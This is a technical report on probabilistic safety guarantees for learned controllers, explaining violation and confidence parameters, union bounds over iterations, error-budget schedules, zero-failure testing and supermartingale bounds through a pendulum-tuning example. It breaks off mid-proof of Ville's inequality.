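# High-probability safety guarantees for learned controllers: how failure probabilities combine over many updates

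## What a high-probability safety guarantee promises

A high-probability safety guarantee is a theorem about a decision rule that a computer has fitted from data. It bounds the chance that the rule will break a stated constraint, and usually also the chance that unrepresentative data have made that first bound false. Engineers want such theorems for machines that must improve while they operate. Nobody has an exact model of a data-centre cooling plant or a walking robot, so the controller has to learn by trial, and a bad trial can wreck the hardware. These theorems draw on control theory, statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a score.

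A learned decision rule, called a controller in control engineering and a policy in reinforcement learning, maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For example, a motor might hold a pendulum upright. A sensor reports the pendulum's angle and angular speed, and the controller multiplies each reading by a number called a gain. The sum of the two products sets the motor's torque. Learning changes only the two gains, written together as θ. The safety constraint is that the pendulum never leans more than 15 degrees from the vertical, and the engineer has 20 experiments to find gains that hold it steady with little motor effort.

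*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost this problem for a pole on a cart. It leaves out the equations of motion on purpose, because the tuning method needs only a measured score from each experiment. *GoSafe* (2021) reports experiments on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The tuning ran for 20 iterations inside the region of gains already trusted and then 100 more exploring beyond it, with a backup controller ready to take over, and the pole never dropped.

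A probability of failure depends on the period it covers. A time step is one sensor reading and one torque command. A rollout is one execution of fixed gains, which lasts 30 seconds in the cart example. An iteration is one round of choosing gains, executing them and updating on the data, and the run consists of 20 iterations. At 100 commands a second, a rollout has 3,000 time steps and the run has 60,000. A 99 per cent probability of safety at each time step allows an average of 30 breaches per rollout, whereas a 99 per cent probability of safety over the whole run leaves a 1 per cent chance of any breach in its 60,000 steps.

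### Two probabilities, ε and δ

Suppose the tuning has ended and the engineer leaves the final gains in service. Draughts and starting angles vary, so even good gains may let the pole pass 15 degrees now and then. The violation probability, ε, is the chance that a future rollout does so. Nobody can observe it directly. A certificate has to infer a bound on it from the experiments, and the experiments were partly a matter of luck, since twenty calm afternoons would flatter poor gains. The confidence parameter, δ, is the chance of data so misleading that the certificate is false. Together they give a nested statement:

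$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{use}}[\text{violation}]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over the data sets the engineer might have collected, and the inner one is over future use of the resulting rule. Computer scientists call such a statement probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately correct" to the tolerated violation probability ε (Samari, Abate and colleagues, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026). With a δ of 0.01, the procedure would issue a false certificate for at most one data set in a hundred. This does not mean that a particular set of gains has a 99 per cent chance of being good.

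The algorithm in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), for example, trains a controller on a subset of the recorded conditions, each a starting state with its disturbances, and stops once the controller meets the specification on all the rest. With confidence 1 − δ over the data, the probability that the controller violates the specification in new conditions is at most a number computed from δ, the size of the subset and the number of conditions available. The bound is tighter when the algorithm needs to train on fewer conditions.

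The two probabilities differ greatly in price. For a certificate fitted by linear programming, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a sufficient number of independent samples:

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+d\Big)$$

Here d is the number of fitted quantities. With d = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 265 samples. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises that to 449, while making ε ten times smaller raises it to 2,643. The number of samples grows slowly as δ shrinks because δ enters only through a logarithm. Even 265 samples is too many for the pendulum if each one requires a rollout, so methods limited to 20 experiments rely on assumptions about how the system behaves between the gains they have tried.

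Another reason to keep ε and δ apart is that only the risk from ε accumulates over steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) turns a one-step guarantee with violation probability ε into a success probability of at least (1 − ε)^K over K steps, while δ stays the same. New noise can cause a violation at every step, but one data set certifies all K steps, so the risk that it was misleading counts only once.

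Many results on safe exploration (learning by trial without breaking the constraint along the way) have only a δ. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a rover that moves predictably over a grid of terrain where each location is either safe or unsafe. Once the rover has learned the terrain, no randomness remains, so the theorem needs no ε. The pendulum is different because gusts make its rollouts vary. Safe-tuning methods typically model an underlying safety margin g(θ), say 15 degrees minus the largest lean, and treat each rollout's deviation from it as noise. A correct bound on g(θ) therefore doesn't cover an individual gusty rollout unless the engineer adds room for the noise. Stenger and colleagues write the safety requirement for the noisy measured value, but the confidence bounds they describe enclose the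 underlying function. This difference matters little when the noise is small.

Notation can also cause confusion. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses δ for the tolerated chance that a rollout leaves the safe set, which is ε in this report, and a barred δ for the confidence parameter.

### One iteration or all twenty

Let F₁ be the event that the gains of iteration 1 break the safety constraint, F₂ the same for iteration 2, and so on up to F₂₀. A per-iteration guarantee bounds each event separately:

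$$\Pr(F_n)\le\delta\quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,20$$

A joint guarantee bounds the chance that any of them occurs:

$$\Pr(F_1\cup F_2\cup\dots\cup F_{20})\le\delta$$

A joint guarantee implies a per-iteration one, because a run with no failures has none at any given iteration. A per-iteration guarantee does not imply a joint one with the same failure probability, because the chance of a failure somewhere in the run depends on how the failures overlap. If each of 20 iterations has a 5 per cent chance of failure and one misleading measurement makes them all fail together, the run also has a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the failures never coincide, the chances add up to 100 per cent, so some iteration is certain to fail. Any probability between these two is also possible. The union bound adds the per-iteration failure probabilities to give a joint guarantee that holds even in the worst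 case, when failures never coincide.

The guarantee an engineer needs depends on how much damage a failure does. A small failure rate per experiment may be enough if the engineer can catch the pole and start again, but if the falling pole will snap the arm off, the engineer needs a joint guarantee, which covers the whole run. Published theorems provide this in different ways. The theorem of Mestres and colleagues covers K updates with probability at least 1 minus K times the failure probability allowed per update, so the guaranteed probability falls linearly as updates are added. Murali and colleagues prove confidence bounds that hold at all time steps at once with probability 1 − δ, however long the rover travels.

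The same choice arises inside a single rollout. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) aim to keep a data centre's temperatures within limits over a whole trajectory of T steps with probability 1 − γ, by requiring probability 1 − γ/T at each step. They note that this can be quite conservative, since each temperature depends on the one just before.

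### The outline of the induction

Most joint guarantees for learning systems are proved by mathematical induction. The proof shows that the first case holds and that each case implies the next, so all of them hold.

The first case is the safe seed, a rule or set of rules that everyone accepts as safe before learning starts. For the pendulum, it might be a stiff, wasteful pair of gains that the engineer has used for years. For a data centre, Lu and colleagues run the fans and water flow at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cold. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting the seed from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It calls the assumption of a safe seed crucial because ensuring safety with no prior knowledge of the system is unrealistic. The theorem assumes the seed is safe, so δ does not cover the possibility that the trusted gains are unsafe.

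In the inductive step, the procedure uses each experiment to look for new safe gains. It computes a lower confidence bound on the safety margin of the gains it has tried and extends that bound to their neighbours. If the margin at the tested gains is at least 6 degrees, and changing the gains by one unit shifts the margin by at most 2 degrees, then all gains within 3 units are safe. The next experiment must use gains from this set, and its data may certify gains further out. In a simulated pendulum experiment in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the search concentrated on the edge of the certified region, where a measurement is most informative about the gains outside it. What the guarantee rules out depends heavily on the chosen constraint. The safety function in that experiment limits the sum of the absolute angles over a rollout, so one large swing can pass if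 the angles stay small the rest of the time.

The step assumes that the margin changes by at most 2 degrees per unit, or obeys some similar limit, and that the measurement noise is bounded. It also assumes that the pendulum itself stays the same. If a bearing wears out between the fifth experiment and the fifteenth, the old data can no longer be relied on to judge new gains.

If the confidence bounds are correct, the next gains are certain to be safe. The guarantee is probabilistic only because the good event, in which every confidence bound used in the run is correct, might not occur. A proof in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows this pattern explicitly. It defines the good event as the intersection of one event per iteration, shows that all the theorem's claims hold deterministically on it, and uses induction from one iteration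 to the next.

The proof must still show that the good event has probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough that the failure probabilities of the separate bounds sum to at most δ. This works even though the iterations are dependent, since each choice of gains depends on all the earlier data. It does assume that each bound remains valid when the data come from such adaptive choices, and that the error budget covers every bound the procedure relied on. If a bound is false at iteration 7, a fall is not certain, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety from that iteration on.

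### Average limits and worst-case proofs

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular is a limit on expected cumulative cost. For the pendulum, the cost might be the number of time steps spent beyond 15 degrees, with an allowed average of 0.5 per rollout. Gains meet that limit if the pole goes beyond 15 degrees for a single step in every second rollout, or for 50 steps in one rollout out of a hundred. A limit on the average does constrain the chance of failure, because the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps. An allowed average of 0.01 therefore caps the violation probability at 1 per cent. But this is a crude way to limit that probability, since it would reject gains that fail in only one rollout in a thousand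 if the pole stays beyond 15 degrees for 100 steps each time.

A theorem can guarantee with high probability that an average stays below a threshold. As and colleagues bound the expected cost of every policy they deploy, and these bounds hold across all episodes with probability 1 − δ. The robot can still hit something in individual rollouts, provided the average cost stays below the threshold. Murali and colleagues object that guarantees in expectation, like those that hold only once learning has finished, are insufficient when a single violation can cause damage. The objection is sound for their rover and weaker for a system where small breaches do little harm. Constrained optimisation, as Stenger and colleagues define it, is even less strict during learning, because only the final gains must satisfy the constraint and the pole may swing too far in every earlier experiment.

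Worst-case proofs are at the other extreme and involve no ε or δ. Given the pendulum's equations of motion and a limit on the disturbances, an engineer may be able to prove that the lean never exceeds 15 degrees from any allowed starting position. A common tool is the barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is below a chosen level at every starting state, is above it at every unsafe state, and cannot rise past it as the system moves. Data can sometimes replace the equations. Samari and colleagues describe methods that sample a grid of states and use a limit on the rate of change to cover the gaps. For a system without randomness the result is deterministic, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. *Training with Hard Constraints* offers both a worst-case certificate and a sampled one, which scales better but may leave a small set of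 states where the certificate's conditions fail. Worst-case proofs are also conditional, either on the equations or on the assumed rate of change.

### Where the approach came from and who uses it

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984 as a theory of what a computer can learn from examples. Control theorists worked on a similar problem with chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation when random disturbances make it impossible to rule violations out. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi set out in 2006, combined the two by replacing an unknown constraint with a finite number of sampled cases and bounding the remaining risk.

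Work on safe exploration added the growing set of trusted rules. In 2015, Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only inputs whose confidence bound clears a safety threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to a quadrotor, with a minimum level of performance as the safety condition. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) then measured the safety constraints separately from performance.

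Safe exploration is still not widely used outside the laboratory. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation (a method that models the unknown score and picks informative experiments) tuned a controller on physical hardware. Sixteen of them use safe exploration, on systems including quadrotors, legged robots and a race car, while 57 use the basic method with no extensions. The reviewers also note that most practical applications set the width of the confidence bounds to a convenient constant, usually 2 or 3 standard deviations, which often invalidates the theorem even when the resulting behaviour is still cautious. The race-car team reported safety violations and traced them to badly chosen model settings.

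In 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended the approach to larger policies, training whole-body movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid and obstacle avoidance for a small Crazyflie drone. Both policies transferred from simulation to hardware without further training. Their theorem allows a small constraint violation, which shrinks with more rollouts and less biased estimates. They acknowledge that the version they ran on the robots does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

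## Adding up failure probabilities over a run

Most joint guarantees for learning systems rest on the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which adds up the failure probabilities of the separate steps. But a learning system chooses each step based on earlier ones, so it is not obvious that the bound still holds.

### The proof when each step depends on the last

Let F_t be the event of a failure at step t, where a step may be an iteration, a rollout or one use of a confidence bound. Let E_t be the event that the first failure of the run happens at step t. A run has at most one first failure, so the events E₁, E₂ and so on exclude each other and their probabilities add exactly. Since E_t can happen only if F_t does, its probability is no larger:

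$$\Pr(F_1\cup\dots\cup F_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(E_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(F_t)$$

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Its right side is the expected number of failures in the run, while its left side counts a run only once however many failures it contains, so the bound is loose when failures cluster.

An engineer tuning a pendulum cannot usually state Pr(F_t) directly, because the gains at iteration t depend on everything that has happened so far. A certificate can supply something else, a bound given the history H_{t−1}, meaning the record of earlier gains and measurements together with the gains chosen for the next experiment:

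$$\Pr(F_t\mid H_{t-1})\le\delta_t\quad\text{for every possible history}$$

The overall probability of F_t is the average of these conditional probabilities over all histories, and an average of numbers that are at most δ_t is itself at most δ_t. After a calm third experiment the procedure might pick bold gains that fail 2 per cent of the time, and after a gusty one timid gains that fail 0.4 per cent of the time. Whatever the weather, the fourth experiment fails with probability at most 2 per cent. Summing over t gives

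$$\Pr(\text{any failure in the run})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, prove a slightly stronger version for self-modifying programs. Their δ_t may depend on the history, so the procedure can choose the risk for each step as it goes, as long as the total stays within δ on every possible path. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same two steps for AI agents, averaging over histories and then applying the union bound.

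The condition on the past matters because a bound that is correct for each rule separately can be badly wrong for the rule that the procedure selects. Suppose 100 sets of gains are all unsafe, and the engineer checks each with a test that wrongly passes an unsafe set 5 per cent of the time. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one set passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is correct for a set named in advance, but not for a set chosen because it passed. Testing the chosen set again on fresh data restores the 5 per cent, because the new test is valid given everything that led to the choice. Alternatively, the engineer can test each set at 0.05 per cent, so that by the union bound the chance of passing any unsafe set is at most 5 per cent.

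### Twenty iterations at 0.1

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) states a per-iteration guarantee for a real pendulum, with 20 iterations and a failure probability of 0.1 in each. The table gives the chance of at least one failure over the 20 iterations, calculated in three ways. The last column uses a much smaller probability per iteration.

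| How the failures relate | Formula | 20 iterations at 0.1 | 20 iterations at 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption (union bound) | Tδ | 2 (vacuous) | 0.05 |
| Independent | 1 − (1 − δ)^T | 0.88 | 0.049 |
| Always together | δ | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

A bound of 2 on the probability of failure is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, and the bound had already reached 1 at the tenth iteration. The per-iteration bounds are too large for their sum to limit the probability of failure, but this doesn't mean that the run will fail. The sum is still informative as a bound on the expected number of failures, which is at most 2.

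Assuming independence improves the figure to 0.88, which is no longer vacuous but still not reassuring. The assumption hardly helps when the probabilities are small. The Šidák correction, from statistics, uses the independence formula to calculate how much risk each step may take. For a total of 5 per cent over 20 steps, it allows 0.00256 per step, against 0.0025 from the union bound. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, extended the correction to tests that arrive one at a time and found a negligible gain in their simulations. Dropping the independence assumption therefore makes the bound only slightly looser when the total risk allowed is small.

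The figure of 0.88 also holds under a weaker condition than independence. If each step fails with probability at most δ given any history, and the history shows whether earlier steps failed, then each step multiplies the probability of a run without failures by at least 1 − δ. Pendulum falls meet this condition because the engineer sees them, but false confidence bounds don't, because nobody can check earlier bounds against the true safety margin.

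If each confidence bound has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the probability that at least one is false during a run can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Suppose the unknown safety margin, as a function of the gains, has one of ten equally likely shapes, and the data give no information about which. If the bound at iteration t leaves out shape t, one of the first ten bounds is certain to be false, though no sensible procedure would choose bounds this way. If every bound leaves out the same shape, say the most jagged, then either all the bounds are false or none are, and the probability of a false bound during the run is 0.1.

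Real tuning is much closer to the second case, because all 20 bounds describe one unknown function and each new bound uses the previous bound's data plus one more experiment. If the margin has a narrow dip between two tested gains, every bound that assumes a smooth curve there will be false until an experiment lands near the dip. A lucky reading in the first experiment also stays in every later data set. Failures caused by gusts are closer to independent, since each rollout has a new gust.

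An engineer still can't claim a failure probability of 0.1 for the whole run, because each iteration adds new noise that may make a previously true bound false. Confidence bounds proven to hold at every iteration at once account for the overlap between failures, so the engineer doesn't have to add up the failure probabilities.

A run may do better than the union bound for reasons other than overlap. Tian and Ramdas point out that the sum includes steps at which no error was possible, and that many tests err less often than their nominal level. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, 40 updates each faced a test with a permitted error of 0.05, so the sum was again 2, but only 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of the runs accepted an update that was no improvement. Overlap can explain little of this gap, because the noise was fresh in every test. In two of the four settings, 55 per cent of the proposed updates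 were no improvement and a quick screen let through a little over a quarter of those. A false acceptance was therefore possible in about six tests per run, which reduces the sum to 0.31. The rest of the gap arises because the tests wrongly accepted far fewer than 5 per cent of the updates they should have rejected.

### Dividing the error budget

To obtain a joint guarantee of 1 − δ, the engineer picks values δ_t that sum to at most δ. Statisticians call this alpha-spending. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits the online form to Foster and Stine (2008) and notes that it holds under any dependence between the tests.

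When the engineer knows the number of iterations T in advance, the obvious choice is to give each one an equal share of the failure budget, δ/T. The budget can also be divided equally among different kinds of failure. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring the risks of AI systems, gives each of three risk components at each of T steps a share of δ/(3T), and describes equal shares as easy to apply but not necessarily efficient. Shares of δ/T use up the budget after T steps. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), on medical trials that add treatments as they go, notes that every test beyond the planned maximum gets a share of zero.

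A run of unknown length needs an infinite list of shares with a finite sum. Two common ones are

$$\delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\delta_t=\frac{\delta}{t(t+1)}$$

The first schedule works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. For the second, 1/[t(t+1)] equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so consecutive terms cancel and the shares up to step T add up to δ(1 − 1/(T+1)), which is less than δ. Both schedules assign most of δ to the first few iterations. The quadratic one assigns 61 per cent to the first iteration, and from the eighth onwards its shares are smaller than those from an equal split over 100 iterations. Wu and colleagues also list a compromise for a known T, in which the share is proportional to 1/t.

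Whichever schedule the engineer chooses, each bound the procedure relies on uses up its share of the allowed failure probability, even if nothing useful results. Restarting the procedure does not reset the total. If two campaigns of 20 experiments each have their own δ of 0.05, the probability that the guarantee fails in at least one of them is up to 0.10.

### What smaller shares cost

A smaller δ_t makes the confidence interval wider, and Hoeffding's inequality shows by how much. Take n independent measurements that always lie within a range of length R. The probability that the true mean is more than w below the measured mean is at most exp(−2nw²/R²). Setting this equal to δ_t and solving for w gives the distance that the engineer must subtract from the measured safety margin:

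$$w=R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}}$$

If a single iteration uses the whole δ of 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Splitting δ equally over 100 iterations gives each one 0.0005, which raises the logarithm to 7.6 and makes the interval √(7.6/3.0), or about 1.6, times as wide. Under the quadratic schedule, iteration 100 gets 0.000003, so the logarithm is 12.7 and the interval is about 2.1 times as wide as with a single iteration.

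| Schedule (total δ = 0.05) | Share at t = 1 | Share at t = 10 | Share at t = 100 | Widening at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ/T, with T = 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.6 |
| Proportional to 1/t, with T = 100 | 0.0096 | 0.00096 | 0.000096 | 1.8 |
| δ/[t(t+1)] | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.0000050 | 2.0 |
| 6δ/(π²t²) | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 0.0000030 | 2.1 |

Suppose the engineer does 50 rollouts with each set of gains and the measured margin varies over a range of 10 degrees. The amount to subtract is 1.7 degrees for a single iteration. At iteration 100, it is 2.8 degrees under the equal split and 3.6 degrees under the quadratic schedule, so gains with a measured margin of 3 degrees pass under the first and fail under the second on the same data. Reducing the amount to 1.7 degrees would take about 127 rollouts under the equal split or 212 under the quadratic schedule, because it falls only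 as the inverse square root of the number of rollouts.

The penalty grows very slowly after that. The quadratic schedule widens the interval by a factor of 2.7 at iteration 10,000 and by a factor of 3.2 at iteration one million. This is why theorists readily accept a schedule that covers any number of iterations. It is less suitable for someone who will stop after 20 experiments and has little data.

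The same schedule appears, less visibly, inside many algorithms for tuning by experiment. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, study a method that models an unknown function as a random smooth curve (a Gaussian process) and, at each round, computes a mean and a standard deviation for every candidate input. The upper confidence bound is the mean plus √β_t standard deviations, with

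$$\beta_t=2\ln\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\,\delta}$$

where |D| is the number of candidates. A normal variable lies more than √β_t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β_t/2), which here equals 6δ/(π²t²) divided by |D|. So the formula is the quadratic schedule with each round's share split equally among the candidates. For 1,000 candidates and a δ of 0.05, the multiplier starts at 4.6 standard deviations and reaches 6.3 at round 100. The 2 or 3 that most practitioners use is well short of that.

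### Runs with no fixed end

For a machine that runs indefinitely, it matters whether the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Suppose that at every step, given no failure so far, the chance of failing is at least some constant c above zero. The chance of surviving T steps is then at most (1 − c)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so the machine will eventually fail with probability 1. With c = 0.001, it has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and at most a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

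The constant in this argument is a lower bound on the true failure rate, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. An upper bound of 0.001 at every step doesn't imply that the machine will ever fail. The lower bound must also hold given that the run has survived so far. If 10 per cent of runs fail at every step and the rest never fail, each step has an overall failure probability of 0.1, but a run that survives the first step has no chance of failing later.

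A failure rate that shrinks too slowly also makes failure certain. Because 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the chance of surviving is at most e raised to minus the sum of the conditional failure rates, which goes to zero when the sum is infinite. *Recurrence and transience of Rademacher series* (2022), a paper on random sums, includes a proof that an event whose conditional probabilities have an infinite sum happens infinitely often. The first failure can still take a long time. A machine whose conditional failure rate at step t is 0.05/t is certain to fail eventually, but it has nearly an even chance of running a million steps without failing.

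When the failure rates have a finite sum, a run may never fail. Suppose the chance of failure at step t, given survival so far, is 1/t², starting at t = 2. The chance of surviving through step T is the product of the terms 1 − 1/t², which simplifies to (T + 1)/(2T). This approaches 1/2 as T grows, so half of all runs never fail. The union bound, which adds the rates, gives a failure probability of at most 0.645, while the true value is 0.5.

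Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, requires such a finite sum for AI systems that modify themselves indefinitely, and at one point calls a system that meets the condition "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability 1. But the condition ensures only that the probability of never accepting an unsafe change is above zero, as the paper's introduction correctly states. In the example above, that probability is one half. A finite sum does ensure with probability 1 that the number of failures is finite, but this is little help if the first failure destroys the machine.

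A shrinking violation rate is often unrealistic for physical machines. An engineer can make δ_t as small as the schedule requires by collecting more data, but more data doesn't stop the gusts. If the final gains have a fixed violation probability ε and the machine stays in service indefinitely, it will eventually fail, so a guarantee for such a machine must cover a stated service life.

### Combining ε and δ in one total

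A failure at iteration t can come about in two ways. Either the certificate for the gains in use was false, which happens with probability at most δ_t, or the certificate was true and the rollout was one of the rare bad ones that it allows for, which happens with probability at most ε_t. By the union bound,

$$\Pr(\text{any failure in the run})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\delta_t+\varepsilon_t)$$

If a single certificate covers all T uses of one fixed rule, its δ counts only once and the total is δ + Tε. With a new certificate at each of 20 iterations, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the total is 2.02. Reducing δ further would barely lower this total, because ε accounts for 99 per cent of it.

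The combined failure probability accounts for randomness in both the data and the controller's later use, so it applies to the procedure as a whole, not to any particular set of gains.

### How many clean trials a small ε needs

Suppose the engineer allows a 5 per cent chance of any failure over 20 uses of one fixed set of gains. Leaving δ aside for the moment, equal shares give ε = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The simplest way to check this without a model of the pendulum is to run the gains many times and see whether they ever fail. If the true failure probability were ε or more, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that probability must be no more than 0.05:

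$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.0025 this requires 1,197 trials. The approximation 3/ε, which gives 1,200, is known as the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact upper limit on the failure probability after n trials without a failure, which is 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α. This is a special case of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

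The required number of trials grows in proportion to the number of uses. At a 5 per cent budget, each use requires about 60 failure-free trials. The last column assumes 30-second rollouts, run back to back.

| Uses to cover | ε needed | Clean trials at 95 per cent confidence | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1,197 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | about 59,900 | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | about 599,000 | 7 months |

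An engineer can feasibly test a pendulum for ten hours but not for seven months. If the machine wears, the trials would also change the machine being tested.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because they leave out δ. At 95 per cent confidence δ is 0.05, so the combined bound from 1,197 trials is 0.05 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.10. To bring the total down to 5 per cent, the engineer could use δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.002, which requires 2,301 clean trials. No other split needs noticeably fewer. If the gains change at every iteration, each new set needs its own trials. With ε still at 0.0025 and a δ of 0.0025 for each of the 20 certificates, that takes 2,394 trials per set, or nearly 48,000 for the run, and the combined bound is still 10 per cent.

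*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as well established for expensive products, where a small number of runs is normal. It mentions a claim that 14 runs without a failure may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. Under the simple model, in which every run has the same chance of failing, 22 runs are needed, and 14 would give only 77 per cent confidence. The smaller figure must therefore rest on further assumptions about how the product fails.

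It is easy to read too much into a record with no failures, because the usual estimate of a failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero whether there has been one clean trial or a million. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning in medicine to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. Twenty clean experiments rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 14 per cent. Controller gains that fail 14 per cent of the time would pass a 20-trial test one time in twenty, but would cause at least one failure in 95 per cent of later 20-use runs. The 120 experiments on the real pendulum in *GoSafe*, none of which dropped the pole, support an average failure rate below 2.5 per cent if one treats them as independent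 trials. Even 2,000 simulated runs without a false acceptance, which Wu and colleagues report for one experiment, leave an upper limit of about 0.19 per cent on the false-acceptance rate.

Having too few clean trials to certify the gains as safe is not evidence that they are unsafe. Gains with a true failure rate of one in a million would almost certainly also produce 20 clean trials in a 20-trial test.

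The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure probability is the same each time, and that the starting angles and draughts are typical of later use. The engineer must fix the number of trials beforehand. An engineer who restarts the count after every fall, without changing the gains, will eventually record 1,197 clean trials in a row however poor the gains are, unless they fail every time. A test with one fall can still support an ε of 0.0025, but only if the engineer had planned about 1,900 trials.

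## Confidence bounds that hold at every iteration at once

Confidence bounds computed from one growing data set tend to fail together, and the union bound does not account for this overlap. A different kind of proof does, and it gives a single guarantee, with one failure probability δ, that covers all iterations of the run at once.

### Why an ordinary confidence interval fails

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the engineer fixes the number of measurements beforehand. Suppose the engineer keeps repeating rollouts with one set of pendulum gains and computes a new interval for the mean safety margin after every rollout. Each interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true mean, but the chance that at least one of them misses it is larger. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this chance in 1969 for normally distributed measurements, and Ludbrook (2003) reproduces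 their figures in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for independent failures and for the union bound.

| Checks at the 5 per cent level | Chance of at least one miss | If the checks were independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.248 | 0.64 | 1 |
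| 50 | 0.320 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.99 | 5 |

The actual chance is far below the other two because each interval shares most of its data with the one before, but it keeps rising with more checks. A similar table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives 0.53 for 1,000 checks and 1 for an unlimited number. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random numbers. As the number of measurements t grows, the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, counted in standard errors, repeatedly returns to about √(2 ln ln t). That quantity grows extremely slowly, but it eventually passes 1.96 and every other fixed value.

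An engineer who knows the number of checks in advance can control the overall error by using a stricter test at each one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson found that ten checks at the 1.07 per cent level keep the overall error at 5 per cent. The union bound would allow only 0.5 per cent per check.

An average of measurements can also be biased when earlier results decide what the engineer measures next. Suppose the true margin of some gains is exactly zero and each reading is off by +1 or −1 degree with equal probability. The engineer stops if the first reading is +1, and otherwise takes one more reading and averages the two. The reported margin is +1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, so it averages +0.25 degrees even though each reading is unbiased. Safe tuning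 has the same problem on a larger scale, because the procedure returns to gains that looked good and abandons gains that looked bad.

### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most the current value. A gambler's fortune is a supermartingale in any game that is fair or favours the house. The gambler can use the whole history to decide how much to bet, but no betting system makes the expected gain positive. Supermartingales are therefore well suited to learning procedures that use earlier results to choose each experiment.

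Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, concerns a supermartingale M₀, M₁, M₂, … that starts at 1 and never becomes negative:

$$\Pr\big(M_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\delta$$

A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding £20, however long the game lasts.

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the fortune reaches 1/δ. The fortune doesn't change after that, so the stopped fortune is still a supermartingale and its expected value after T rounds is at most 1. Let A_T be the event that the fortune reached 1/δ within T rounds. The stopped fortune is at least 1/δ if A_T happens and at least zero if it doesn't, which gives

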